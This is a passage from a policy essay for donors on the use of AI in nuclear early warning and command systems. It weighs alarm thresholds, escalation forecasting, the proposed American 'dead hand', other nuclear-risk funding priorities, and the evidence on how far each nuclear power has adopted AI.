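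Lin suggests that AI could also help keep unreliable people away from the weapons. The Pentagon continuously evaluates everyone with nuclear duties for problems such as debt, drug use and security violations. AI could sort this information and flag cases for a human reviewer, or help confirm people's identity at a door from the way they walk. This would reduce the risk of unauthorized use, which is largely separate from the risk of false warning.

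None of these uses would stop a rival from using AI to hunt for missiles. Horowitz argues that such a hunt is harder than it sounds, because an attacker would have to track many mobile launchers at once, pass their positions to its own forces and hit them before they moved again. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating. Horowitz also suggests that uncrewed bombers or submarines, which can stay out for months, might give a country with few nuclear weapons a more reliable second strike. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on any uncrewed craft that it can recall. They note that in 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, which then flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

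The safety argument is therefore strongest for false or corrupted warnings and for the time available to decide during a missile attack. It is weaker for crises that begin in a conventional war. Lin gives the example of an AI system authorized to attack satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which would increase the danger even if neither side used AI in its nuclear command.

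### Where to set the alarm

Whether AI reduces false alarms depends partly on where people set the alarm threshold. A warning program scores each suspicious signal, and someone must decide how high the score has to be to sound an alarm. Raising the threshold prevents more false alarms caused by glare from the Sun, but also causes the program to miss more real launches.

*Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) reports error rates from a much less dangerous setting, where a neural network was used to predict when the hot gas in a fusion reactor was about to become unstable. With one choice of thresholds, 10.1 percent of its results were false alarms and 4.4 percent were missed alarms. Changing the thresholds could reduce the missed alarms, but only by increasing the false alarms.

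Invented numbers can illustrate the same trade-off in missile warning. Suppose satellites pick up 1,600 suspicious but harmless heat signals a year, roughly the number of conferences that duty officers held in 1979. The detector's scores for harmless signals follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for real launches follow a curve of the same shape with an average of 4. An improved detector raises the average for real launches to 6, which separates the two groups better.

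| Detector | Alarm threshold | Real launches missed | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1 | 0.1% | 254 |
| Existing | 2 | 2.3% | 36 |
| Existing | 3 | 16% | 2 |
| Improved | 2 | 0.003% | 36 |
| Improved | 3 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Improved | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05 (one in 20 years) |

With the threshold at 3, the improved detector gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer launches than the existing one does at 2. But if a commander keeps the threshold at 2, the improved detector will give exactly as many false alarms as the old one and only miss fewer launches. Armed forces that fear a surprise attack may well prefer that setting.

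Decision theory offers a rule for choosing the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a signal is an attack before anyone has seen its score, *M* the harm from missing an attack, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The alarm should sound when

(probability of this score in an attack ÷ probability of this score otherwise) > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*F* ÷ *M*).

If *p* is one in a million and missing an attack is as harmful as a false alarm, the score has to be about a million times more likely in an attack than otherwise. If missing an attack is 100 times as harmful, the score only has to be about 10,000 times more likely. Under the same rule, leaders should accept weaker evidence in a crisis, when they believe *p* is higher.

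The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. A low threshold makes sense if the alarm only brings officers to a conference call, but a false alarm that leads to a launch starts a nuclear war. The harm from missing an attack depends on a country's forces. A government with submarines that would survive an attack can retaliate later, so it loses less by waiting and can demand stronger evidence. Lin makes the related argument that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command separately from a country's weapons and plans.

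A large attack is also easier to recognize than a single launch. If satellites missed one missile in six, they would still detect most of an attack with hundreds of missiles. Engineers could have a program report an attack only after it had detected, say, twenty launches, which is close to how Petrov reasoned. This would screen out isolated errors, but it would miss a small strike on the capital and would not help when a single fault produces many false readings at once, as the faulty chip did in 1980.

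### Predicting an enemy's reaction

Robert Peters works on national security at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes that the Pentagon use AI, including language models, to understand how a conflict could escalate, while people make every decision about nuclear use. The software would combine profiles of Chinese leaders with estimates of China's aims, forces and stake in the conflict.

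Peters imagines the United States destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The program might predict a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander with orders to answer a Chinese nuclear strike could also ask the program which option was most likely to end the war, and its answer would be one input among several.

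Using AI to forecast an enemy's reactions addresses a danger that better sensors cannot reduce, since a government can correctly identify every missile and still misjudge what will provoke the other side. Even a rough forecast might alert planners to a reaction they had not considered.

Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's behavior better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But it is hard to see how anyone could test whether its predictions are better. The imaginary forecast gives a 12 percent chance of some nuclear response. If the true figure were 3 percent, one would expect one or two nuclear responses in fifty such crises instead of six, so it would take dozens of crises to detect the error. No nuclear power has ever answered a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Analysts could test a language model on other past crises, but its training data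 probably includes how they ended.

Lin considers judging intent a poor use of AI for this reason and prefers tasks where people can check the answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an Arms Control Association article that Peters quotes, the retired general John Shanahan warns that no current simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis. O'Brien adds that an enemy will feed false data to American sensors before a war and may destroy many of them once it starts.

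In Peters's defense, nobody has tested human planners on such crises either. But human planners rarely state their guesses to the nearest percent, and a precise figure may look more reliable than it is. A forecast of 2 percent could encourage a commander to order a strike that a worried adviser would have opposed. If China consulted a similar program, this could also lead to the "artificial escalation" that Chaudhry and Klein fear.

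### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, hold that deterrence requires an adversary to believe that the United States can detect an attack, choose a response and order it in time. They think the time available to do this is shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but ICBMs take about thirty minutes and submarine-launched missiles about fifteen. They quote a RAND engineer's figure of perhaps six minutes for hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more. Stealthy cruise missiles may escape detection altogether. They think replacing old command equipment with newer versions would not solve the problem.

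Lowther and McGiffin consider three solutions besides AI. The United States could build forces more likely to survive a first strike, for example by putting ICBMs on trucks and trains. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same danger and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin see serious drawbacks in each. Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, then select and order one of the responses the president had approved in advance.

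The proposal drew a lot of criticism. *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019) replied that AI was only one of the four options and that the main concern was the lack of time. Lowther also objected that critics expect AI to be perfect when people are not, and argued that several layers of safeguards could protect against errors by either. Lowther and the proposal's co-author returned to the idea in March 2024 in a War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

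The proposed American "dead hand" is less like the Soviet Perimeter system than its name suggests. Perimeter had to confirm nuclear explosions before it could transmit launch orders. As Depp and Scharre explain, Perimeter was supposed to let Soviet leaders wait when a warning was doubtful, because they knew someone would retaliate even if they died. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming missiles, so it would not give anyone a reason to wait.

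O'Brien disputes the claim that warning time is shrinking. Russia's Avangard, a glider that a ballistic missile carries part of the way, is slower than an ordinary ICBM over long distances. Deep Cuts' *Escalation risks of Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2024) also finds that such gliders would not arrive significantly sooner than existing ballistic missiles on a low trajectory. Very short warning is also not new. According to *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), submarine-launched missiles could already destroy most silos within 7 to 13 minutes.

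AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that hypersonic gliders are not much faster than ICBMs, but argues that they can maneuver around sensors and leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. Both sides may be partly right. Satellites should still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glider, so the first warning would come as early as it does now. But radar might detect the low-flying glider much later, which would delay confirmation. Leaders would then have to rely on satellite data alone for longer, and it would be unwise to let a machine launch automatically during that time.

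Less dangerous measures could also make sure that someone can retaliate. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. Submarines could also carry a letter with the president's instructions in case the government is destroyed. Depp and Scharre would strengthen second-strike forces. Lowther and McGiffin reply that waiting for a first strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of the leadership. But an automatic launch would not stop the incoming missiles, so the threat of one could save those people only by deterring the attack.

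Even if an automatic launch system deterred some attacks, it would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in 10,000 each year and the system would cut it in half. If a mistaken launch is as harmful as an attack, the system is worth having only if it launches by mistake less than once in 20,000 years on average, and nobody could demonstrate that in advance. Engineers could reduce the risk by setting a very high alarm threshold, but then the system would miss more real attacks, and an adversary might look for an attack that would not trigger it.

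Lowther was right to expect AI to improve quickly, and O'Brien's doubts about whether a computer could handle ambiguous information now look weaker than the points about missiles. But even with better AI, the other remedies would work just as well, and there would still be no real attack on which to test the system. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. Horowitz expects countries that doubt their ability to retaliate, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a government could also use an automatic system to make threats during an invasion.

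Lowther and McGiffin address a real fear that an attack could kill everyone with the authority to respond. But their system would turn a false warning into a war and confirm rivals' suspicions that American forces might launch without a human decision.

### Fund safety work, or leave it to defense ministries?

A donor who accepts the safety argument might conclude that there is nothing to fund. Governments own the systems and the secret data, and they have far more money. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States will spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over a decade. Ruhl estimates that all nuclear philanthropy totals $30 million a year, or about 0.03 percent of that amount over the same period. Horowitz, whose research Carnegie partly funded, adds that armed forces want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control. The American military already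 hesitates to adopt AI in critical systems because AI is difficult to test.

But good intentions did not prevent the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. At the federation's February 2026 meeting, participants said that testing was falling behind the development of new uses, that policymakers often did not understand the models, and that AI developers often did not understand nuclear operations. The federation suggests testing how often tools raise false alarms, how they respond to deliberate manipulation, and how well people and software perform together. It would start with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance and finding software flaws, and require a new review before anyone moved a tool into a more sensitive role. The Future of Life Institute, which favors strict limits on military AI, paid for the meeting, but Lin, who views the technology more favorably, reaches similar conclusions.

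Lin's criteria could help donors and officials decide which uses of AI to support. AI is less risky when mistakes do little harm, companies already use something similar, and people have time to review the output and can check whether it was right. It is also less risky if the rest of the system can work without it and people can limit the damage when it fails. Software that predicts when a part will break does well on most of these tests, but software that decides whether an attack is under way does badly because the stakes are enormous, people have little time to review its output, and nobody can test it on a real attack. Peters's forecasts might allow time for review if planners prepared them before a war, but nobody could check them against a known answer.

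Lin is also skeptical of international limits on AI in nuclear forces, because even inspectors inside a building could not reliably tell what a computer's code was for. A donor who agreed with Lin would prioritize national standards over treaty proposals. Horowitz sees more value in informal cooperation, such as an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea.

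A donor's best opportunities are probably in research that does not need secret data. Researchers could use simulated warnings to test whether experienced operators make better decisions with one program, two independent programs or none, and whether they notice when the software is wrong. They could also compare displays, including labels such as "fueling" and "preparing to launch", and publish standards that a ministry could write into a contract. Defense ministries can pay for the sensors, maintenance software and cyber defenses themselves. A grant for testing is most likely to be useful if officials agree beforehand to consider the results when they buy or redesign a system.

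## The case for spending the money on other nuclear dangers

A donor can want AI in warning systems to be well tested and still decide to fund something else. One argument is that AI only worsens dangers that would exist without it, so the money should go to addressing the causes of those dangers. Another is that AI is a serious danger, but mostly in intelligence work and conventional war rather than in NC3. A donor persuaded by the first argument might leave AI work altogether, while one persuaded by the second would keep funding it but focus on different software.

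### Dangers that AI did not create

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, has set out most of the argument about causes. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates, he said the rush to put AI into nuclear command was "exacerbating" a risk of nuclear war that was already the highest since the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal. Some nuclear powers still plan for prompt retaliation, and they barely talk to each other. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

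Changing nuclear posture could matter more than making rules about AI. In a simple model, the yearly chance that a false warning leads to nuclear war is the chance that a convincing false warning reaches a leader, multiplied by the chance that the leader then launches. Rules about AI mainly reduce false warnings, while a change of posture makes a launch in response less likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a convincing false warning reaches a leader once in 50 years. A leader whose plans allow a prompt launch would fire in one out of 100 such cases, and a leader who plans to wait for nuclear detonations would fire in one out of 1,000. Suppose also that careless use of AI doubles the number of false warnings.

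| Posture | Yearly risk with careful use of AI | Yearly risk with careless use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt launch | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Waiting for detonations | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

Starting from prompt launch and careless AI, good software rules would halve the risk, while a change of posture would cut it by 90 percent. If governments changed their posture first, the software rules would prevent only a tenth as much risk. This ranking depends on how much careless AI increases false warnings. If it made them twenty times as common, software rules would remove 95 percent of the risk and a change of posture 90 percent. The two would be equally useful if it made them ten times as common.

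The model covers only wars that start with a false warning. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to agree that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter a nuclear attack, which would make it harder to justify using them when losing a conventional war. As a first step, Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. By Kimball's count, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each, China has about 550 including silos that are still empty, and France and Britain have about 96 together. Governments could verify most of the freeze with their own satellites, which avoids the inspection problem that makes Lin skeptical of limits on software. Kimball thinks a freeze would also improve conditions for talks about AI.

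But China would have to accept fewer launchers than either of its main rivals. It had already turned down nuclear talks in 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). A change of posture might reduce risk more than a software rule would, but funding work toward it could still be a worse use of a grant if no grant is likely to bring it about.

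Horowitz thinks countries are more tempted to automate when they are unsure of their ability to retaliate, which is another reason to work on the causes of automation. If Horowitz is right, measures that protect second-strike forces would also reduce the risk from AI, without requiring agreement on what the software may do. But he admits in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that there is not yet enough evidence to test such claims.

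AI may also influence nuclear posture. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a country afraid of falling behind in AI might adopt a launch-on-warning posture or automate more of its nuclear forces. If so, a donor could not treat posture as the cause of the danger and AI as something that only makes it worse. So far this is mostly a prediction. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), the Princeton researchers Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who have a Carnegie grant to study the question, see "little evidence" that the past decade's technology has significantly changed any country's nuclear strategy. Their judgment supports treating posture as the cause today, but it does not rule out that AI will change strategies later.

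Kimball still wants donors to fund work on AI. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, Kimball asks the Arms Control Association's supporters for a special gift to pay for its project on AI "firebreaks", meaning barriers that stop software from taking a step toward nuclear use without human approval. Kimball would physically disconnect AI in early warning from launch systems and keep AI out of nuclear target selection. People who start from concerns about AI often recommend similar measures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended technical criteria for keeping humans involved in nuclear processes, along with a broad set of risk reduction and crisis management measures with China and Russia.

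These lists show that the measures are compatible, but not which one a donor should fund first. Diplomats also have limited time. King's College London's *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024) proposes a science and technology working group within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but cautions against letting it distract from the treaty's main objectives. That concern seems reasonable, because the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

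### AI errors that start a crisis elsewhere

A guest commentator in AI Frontiers criticizes grantmakers, including Carnegie and the Future of Life Institute, for funding studies of whether AI models would choose nuclear war, when no leader is likely to hand over that decision. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear targeting, because the targets are large and mostly chosen in advance. They need it in conventional war, where they have to find moving targets, strike them, check the damage and start again.

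Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopted AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* in September 2026 that AI in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting could affect how leaders interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions. Williams therefore considers debates about human control of nuclear command too narrow, and wants governments to use independent fail-safe reviews to find out where AI is already in use.

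In response to news that an AI-assisted intelligence error had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship, Keating (2026) argued in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the bigger danger may be people acting on what AI tells them. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source.

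Conventional war also creates far more opportunities for such errors. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. If one target in 10,000 were a mistake serious enough to draw in a nuclear power, a war on that scale would produce one such mistake in a month, whereas a convincing false missile warning might come once in decades. Each mistake would be much less likely than a false warning to lead to nuclear use, since leaders would have time to apologize or explain, but there could be many more of them.

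One of the strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Agahi treats it as an example of what can happen when staff do not verify the intelligence behind an AI assessment. Keating thinks the cause was probably outdated data, and says questions remain about the role of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. The strike is good evidence that bad data can get through a fast targeting process, but weaker evidence about AI in particular.

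A mistake in a conventional conflict could lead to nuclear use in several ways. Kimball mentions a cyberattack on a command system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim could mistake it for an attack on its nuclear arsenal. Conventional fighting between nuclear powers can also escalate quickly without such a misreading. In May 2025, a conflict between India and Pakistan grew within days to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

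Other dangers could arise in peacetime. The 32 experts interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* raised the possibility of attackers using AI and personal data against the people responsible for nuclear security, and of AI helping with proliferation or terrorism. The AI Frontiers commentator says that governments can count a rival's ships and missiles but cannot easily measure its AI. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Similar mistakes about AI could be harder to correct, and could speed up an arms race or lead a government to believe it has to strike first.

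These arguments count against grants limited to NC3, but not against AI work in general. Longview Philanthropy seems to accept part of the criticism already, since its current fund page lists AI-enabled targeting as a concern alongside command and control.

Funders also have a reason to keep some money on NC3 even if most AI errors happen elsewhere. After the Minab strike, Palantir, which makes Maven, changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. Armed forces that use a tool every day discover its faults, sometimes only after terrible harm. Officers who watch for nuclear attacks cannot learn this way because no such attack has ever come, so they may learn more from outside testing than forces that use their tools daily. They would also have only minutes to catch an error.

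### What the alternatives aim to do

Arms control researchers design limits on weapons and ways to verify them, so that governments have a proposal ready when they want one. The Quincy Institute, for example, recommended that the Trump administration accept Russia's offer to extend New START for a year, together with verification and transparency measures.

Crisis channels let rivals ask each other what a missile test or troop movement means before they act on a guess. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026) lists a project by Inter Mediate to work on such channels between pairs of nuclear rivals.

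Researchers who model the effects of nuclear war try to estimate the damage more accurately, hoping that leaders and diplomats will take it into account. The consortium is funding one such project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

Preparing for survival means planning how to keep people fed and societies functioning after a nuclear war, in case prevention fails. Longview's fund considers proposals for this work under the name "civilizational resilience".

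A donor can value most of these alternatives without deciding how dangerous AI is. Food reserves would help survivors whether the war began with a faulty chip, a misleading AI assessment or a deliberate order. This helps donors who find the evidence on AI too thin, although it doesn't show how well each kind of work succeeds.

### The reply that AI work can open other doors

The funders do not see AI as a rival to these causes. When Carnegie Corporation of New York announced twenty grants, it named eroding arms control, emerging technologies and the speed of modern crises as sources of escalation. Perry World House, whose research Longview and PAX sapiens support through the consortium, argues that AI could revive cooperation that has stalled elsewhere.

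Perry World House considers Cold War treaties between two superpowers a poor model now that the United States, Russia and China are all major nuclear powers. The political disputes that could lead to war are also unlikely to end soon. But governments' worries about military AI have already led to modest progress outside formal arms control, so Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on other nuclear issues.

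Perry World House answers the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy by arguing that the relevant pace is that of military adoption, which is slow enough for an agreement to stay useful for years. It also argues that AI's commercial origins help, because some standards and testing methods are already public and negotiators could refer to them without revealing secret programs. These points are sensible for civilian software, but they may not help much with a secret model that a defense ministry has trained on its own data.

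Some evidence suggests that China is more open to discussing new technologies. Jiang (2026) points out that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was the first to give a chapter to space, cyberspace and AI, and expects China to take a more active role on these subjects. But China also complains in the white paper that missile defense and military uses of AI are upsetting the strategic balance. It may want to talk about AI mainly to restrain American advantages, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

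AI also gives researchers a way to meet officials. Staff of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) discussed their findings on AI and NC3 with practitioners at Strategic Command's 2026 symposium (Cortino, *IST at STRATCOM*, 2026). The institute had already brought together policy, military and technology experts in April 2025, and its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* announced more money from Longview to look for common ground. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Donald Bacon, a Republican, both contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting (FAS, 2026).

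This kind of access has some value, since few officers at a deterrence symposium would probably ask for advice on disarmament. But a meeting about AI does not show that officials will later discuss launch posture or limits on weapons. Kimball thinks the nuclear powers have also failed so far to hold sustained talks on human control of AI, which is a reason to doubt that they will. If the same political hostility blocks talks on both subjects, starting with AI will not avoid it.

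At least one funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, has asked applicants to study whether new technologies make future arms control agreements more or less likely.

The reply must also account for limited budgets. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first open call and funded twelve, so a grant for AI may well displace another good project. This has hardly happened yet. None of the twelve project titles mentions AI, although Perry World House's refers to emerging technologies, and several concern outer space. That round of grants does not fit the AI Frontiers complaint that dramatic AI scenarios attract the money.

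### What would settle the choice

Donors would benefit most from knowing how much AI changes the number of serious false warnings. If realistic tests with trained officers showed a small increase, or a decrease, the case for working on posture and dialogue would be much stronger. A tenfold increase would make software rules about as valuable as the change of posture in the example above. Donors would also need to know whether armed forces are putting AI into warning and decision support at all, and whether those systems depend on the same data and software as conventional intelligence.

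A record of AI-related military errors would help show where the danger lies. It would need to note how far each error got before someone caught it and whether it involved a nuclear power. If most of the serious cases began in targeting or intelligence, a donor should move money there even if NC3 remained poorly tested.

The claim that a focus on AI leads to wider nuclear talks and attracts new donors is easier to check. Researchers could track whether officials who have refused arms control talks attend AI dialogues, and whether attendees go on to discuss missile tests, launch posture or crisis channels. Grantmakers could publish whether their AI grants brought in new donors or took money from projects they would otherwise have funded.

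## How far AI has entered nuclear systems

Armed forces already use AI regularly in intelligence work and conventional targeting, and mistakes in either can affect a nuclear crisis. There is much less public evidence of AI inside NC3. For the United States, it consists mainly of development projects, experiments and commanders' statements about what they want. For the other nuclear powers, there is little beyond inference. The funders' claim that the danger is already present is therefore well supported for the systems around nuclear command, but inside warning and command the danger is mostly in the future, unless governments have secretly adopted more AI than is publicly known.

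### The United States

Participants at the February 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists took it as given that AI is already part of some components of NC3. They sorted the possible uses into eight groups: weapons research, monitoring, advice to decision-makers, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing them. The federation describes what AI systems do now only for monitoring, which includes early warning. For the other groups, it describes what they can or may do. The list names no programs, so it is unclear whether the AI already in NC3 assesses missile launches or predicts when a generator will fail.

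The most specific public example of AI in early warning is the missile-identification software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. NORAD has also tested AI, though not to detect missiles in flight. In July 2021 its commander at the time, General Glen VanHerck, described tests in which software searched satellite images and other intelligence for unusual changes, such as extra cars in a military parking lot, and alerted an analyst. VanHerck said this could give leaders days of warning instead of hours or minutes, and that people would still make every decision. This is close to the "strategic warning" that worried Ruhl, for which the Soviet Union monitored blood banks. The extra time would be valuable, but the changes such software detects can have many innocent explanations.

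Commanders have become more open to AI in decision support. In 2019 John Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before using it. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a military intelligence conference that AI would improve leaders' decisions but must never make those decisions for them. He also expected AI to help combine conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. In written testimony to Congress in March 2025, he again presented AI as a way to speed up human decisions. Cotton described what Strategic Command wants, but he didn't identify any tool that a commander or president would use during an attack.

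Cotton's remark about combining conventional and nuclear forces may matter more than the promise about decisions. If both kinds of force depend on the same data and planning software, an error in a conventional tool can reach nuclear planners even if no one has installed AI in NC3. Replacing old command equipment could add to this problem. The federation notes that proposals to use commercial systems in the new architecture raise questions about which reliability standards would apply.

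Among the uses of AI in NC3, cyber defense appears to be furthest along. It could protect the links that carry warnings and orders. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses had become a lower priority, but they gave cybersecurity as an example of work that had continued. They did not say whether these tools were already protecting live networks.

There is more evidence of AI outside NC3. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon had secret programs to find mobile nuclear missiles with AI, that the military was testing a prototype, and that the budget request for one program was $83 million. Much of that report relied on unnamed officials. In 2025 Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, put OpenAI's models on a supercomputer that it uses for classified research. That work concerns the weapons and the science behind them, so researchers would have years to find an error. AI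 is used most extensively in conventional war. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon used AI in Iran to support intelligence analysis and planning.

Cotton's enthusiasm is compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgment, because he was describing what one command hoped to do and they were describing the whole department's priorities. Their judgment is the opinion of two well-informed outsiders, not an inventory, but it fits the rest of the record and counts against the idea that the Pentagon is rushing to put AI into nuclear warning.

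AI could also influence nuclear decisions without anyone intending it to. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models "at all classification levels". They presumably include intelligence analysts and planners at Strategic Command. One of them could use a general-purpose chatbot to summarize reports on Russian submarine movements, and the summary could influence a nuclear assessment even though nobody had approved the chatbot for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Rules that apply only to NC3 equipment would not cover this.

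### Russia and China

Perimeter is Russia's oldest and best-documented automated system. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that it still existed and was on duty. The Soviet version followed fixed rules and left the last step to officers. Russia may have modernized it since, but there is no good public evidence that it has added machine learning.

Discussions of Russian nuclear AI often mention Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. Poseidon would have to navigate for long periods without contact, which requires some autonomy but not necessarily machine learning. It is also a weapon rather than a command system, and a person could still decide whether to launch it, though recalling it might be difficult.

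Ukraine has supplied a better example of AI affecting Russia's nuclear forces. On June 1, 2025, it attacked several Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks, damaging or destroying more than ten aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost contact with their operators used AI to complete the mission. Surprise probably mattered more to the result than AI did, but the attack is still a case of the fourth route, in which AI threatens nuclear forces from outside. Russian doctrine allows nuclear use in response to attacks that would undermine the country's ability to retaliate, so it is reassuring that Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Russia might not hold back after a similar U.S. attack on its submarines or missile launchers.

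China has strong reasons to consider AI for early warning. Its warning system is new, so it has less old equipment to work around than the United States does. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's armed forces estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that a command center can receive the alert within three to four minutes. Ordinary software could achieve those times, so they show that China wants fast warning but not whether it uses machine learning to get it.

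Chinese work on decision support is easier to find, though it concerns conventional war. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a planning system that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The researchers said it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. The speed is the developers' own claim, and it doesn't show whether the assessments were any good. Nor does a university project show that the Communist Party leadership would trust a program with nuclear advice, and the leadership's determination to control its armed forces may make it more cautious than American planners expect.

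### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

Britain and France rely mainly on submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so they have less need for faster warning software. Britain receives American warning data and operates one of the five large radars in the American network. If the United States changed how it processes that data, British officers could see different information even if Britain had not decided to adopt AI. Britain's own large project is a "digital targeting web", a network to link sensors and weapons for conventional war, which it plans to have in operation in 2027.

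The French navy has tested AI that helps its acoustic analysts, known as "golden ears", sort underwater recordings. These analysts traditionally identify ships and submarines by listening. Software that does this well could help French submarines avoid detection, but a rival could use similar software to hunt them. The same technology might therefore protect one second-strike force and endanger another.

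India and Pakistan have stronger reasons to worry about time, because missiles could cross between them in minutes. Neither has a satellite warning system like the American one, so AI has little missile-warning data to process. The documented uses of AI are conventional. In October 2025 an Indian Army general said that AI had helped combine intelligence during the fighting with Pakistan that May. Pakistan's air force has had an AI research center since 2020. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that India had used autonomous munitions and cruise missiles able to carry nuclear warheads in the May conflict. He said this was the first such use by one nuclear power against another. That is an accusation by one side, but a country under attack by a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead may not know which one is coming.

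North Korea has published less than any of these countries. In 2022 it passed a law under which its forces would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Outsiders cannot tell whether the law refers to a machine or to standing orders for officers.

In the table, "fielded" means that armed forces use the system in their normal work, and "alleged" means that the evidence comes mainly from unnamed sources or an opponent.

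| Country | Use | Where AI enters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Identifying missiles for the Space Force | Warning | In development in 2024 |
| United States | Advice for nuclear commanders | Decision support | Planned |
| United States | Cyber defense of NC3 | Warning and transmission of orders | Under way, extent unclear |
| United States | Searching for early signs of an attack | Outside NC3, feeding warning | Tested |
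| United States | Finding mobile nuclear missiles | Outside NC3 | Alleged |
| United States | Conventional intelligence and planning | Outside NC3 | Fielded |
| Russia | Perimeter | Transmission of orders | Fielded, no good evidence of AI |
| China | Missile warning | Warning | No good evidence of AI |
| China | Assessing battlefield scenarios | Outside NC3 | Tested, according to its developers |
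| Britain | Digital targeting web | Outside NC3 | Planned |
| France | Sorting underwater recordings | Outside NC3 | Tested |
| India | Combining battlefield intelligence | Outside NC3 | Fielded, according to the army |
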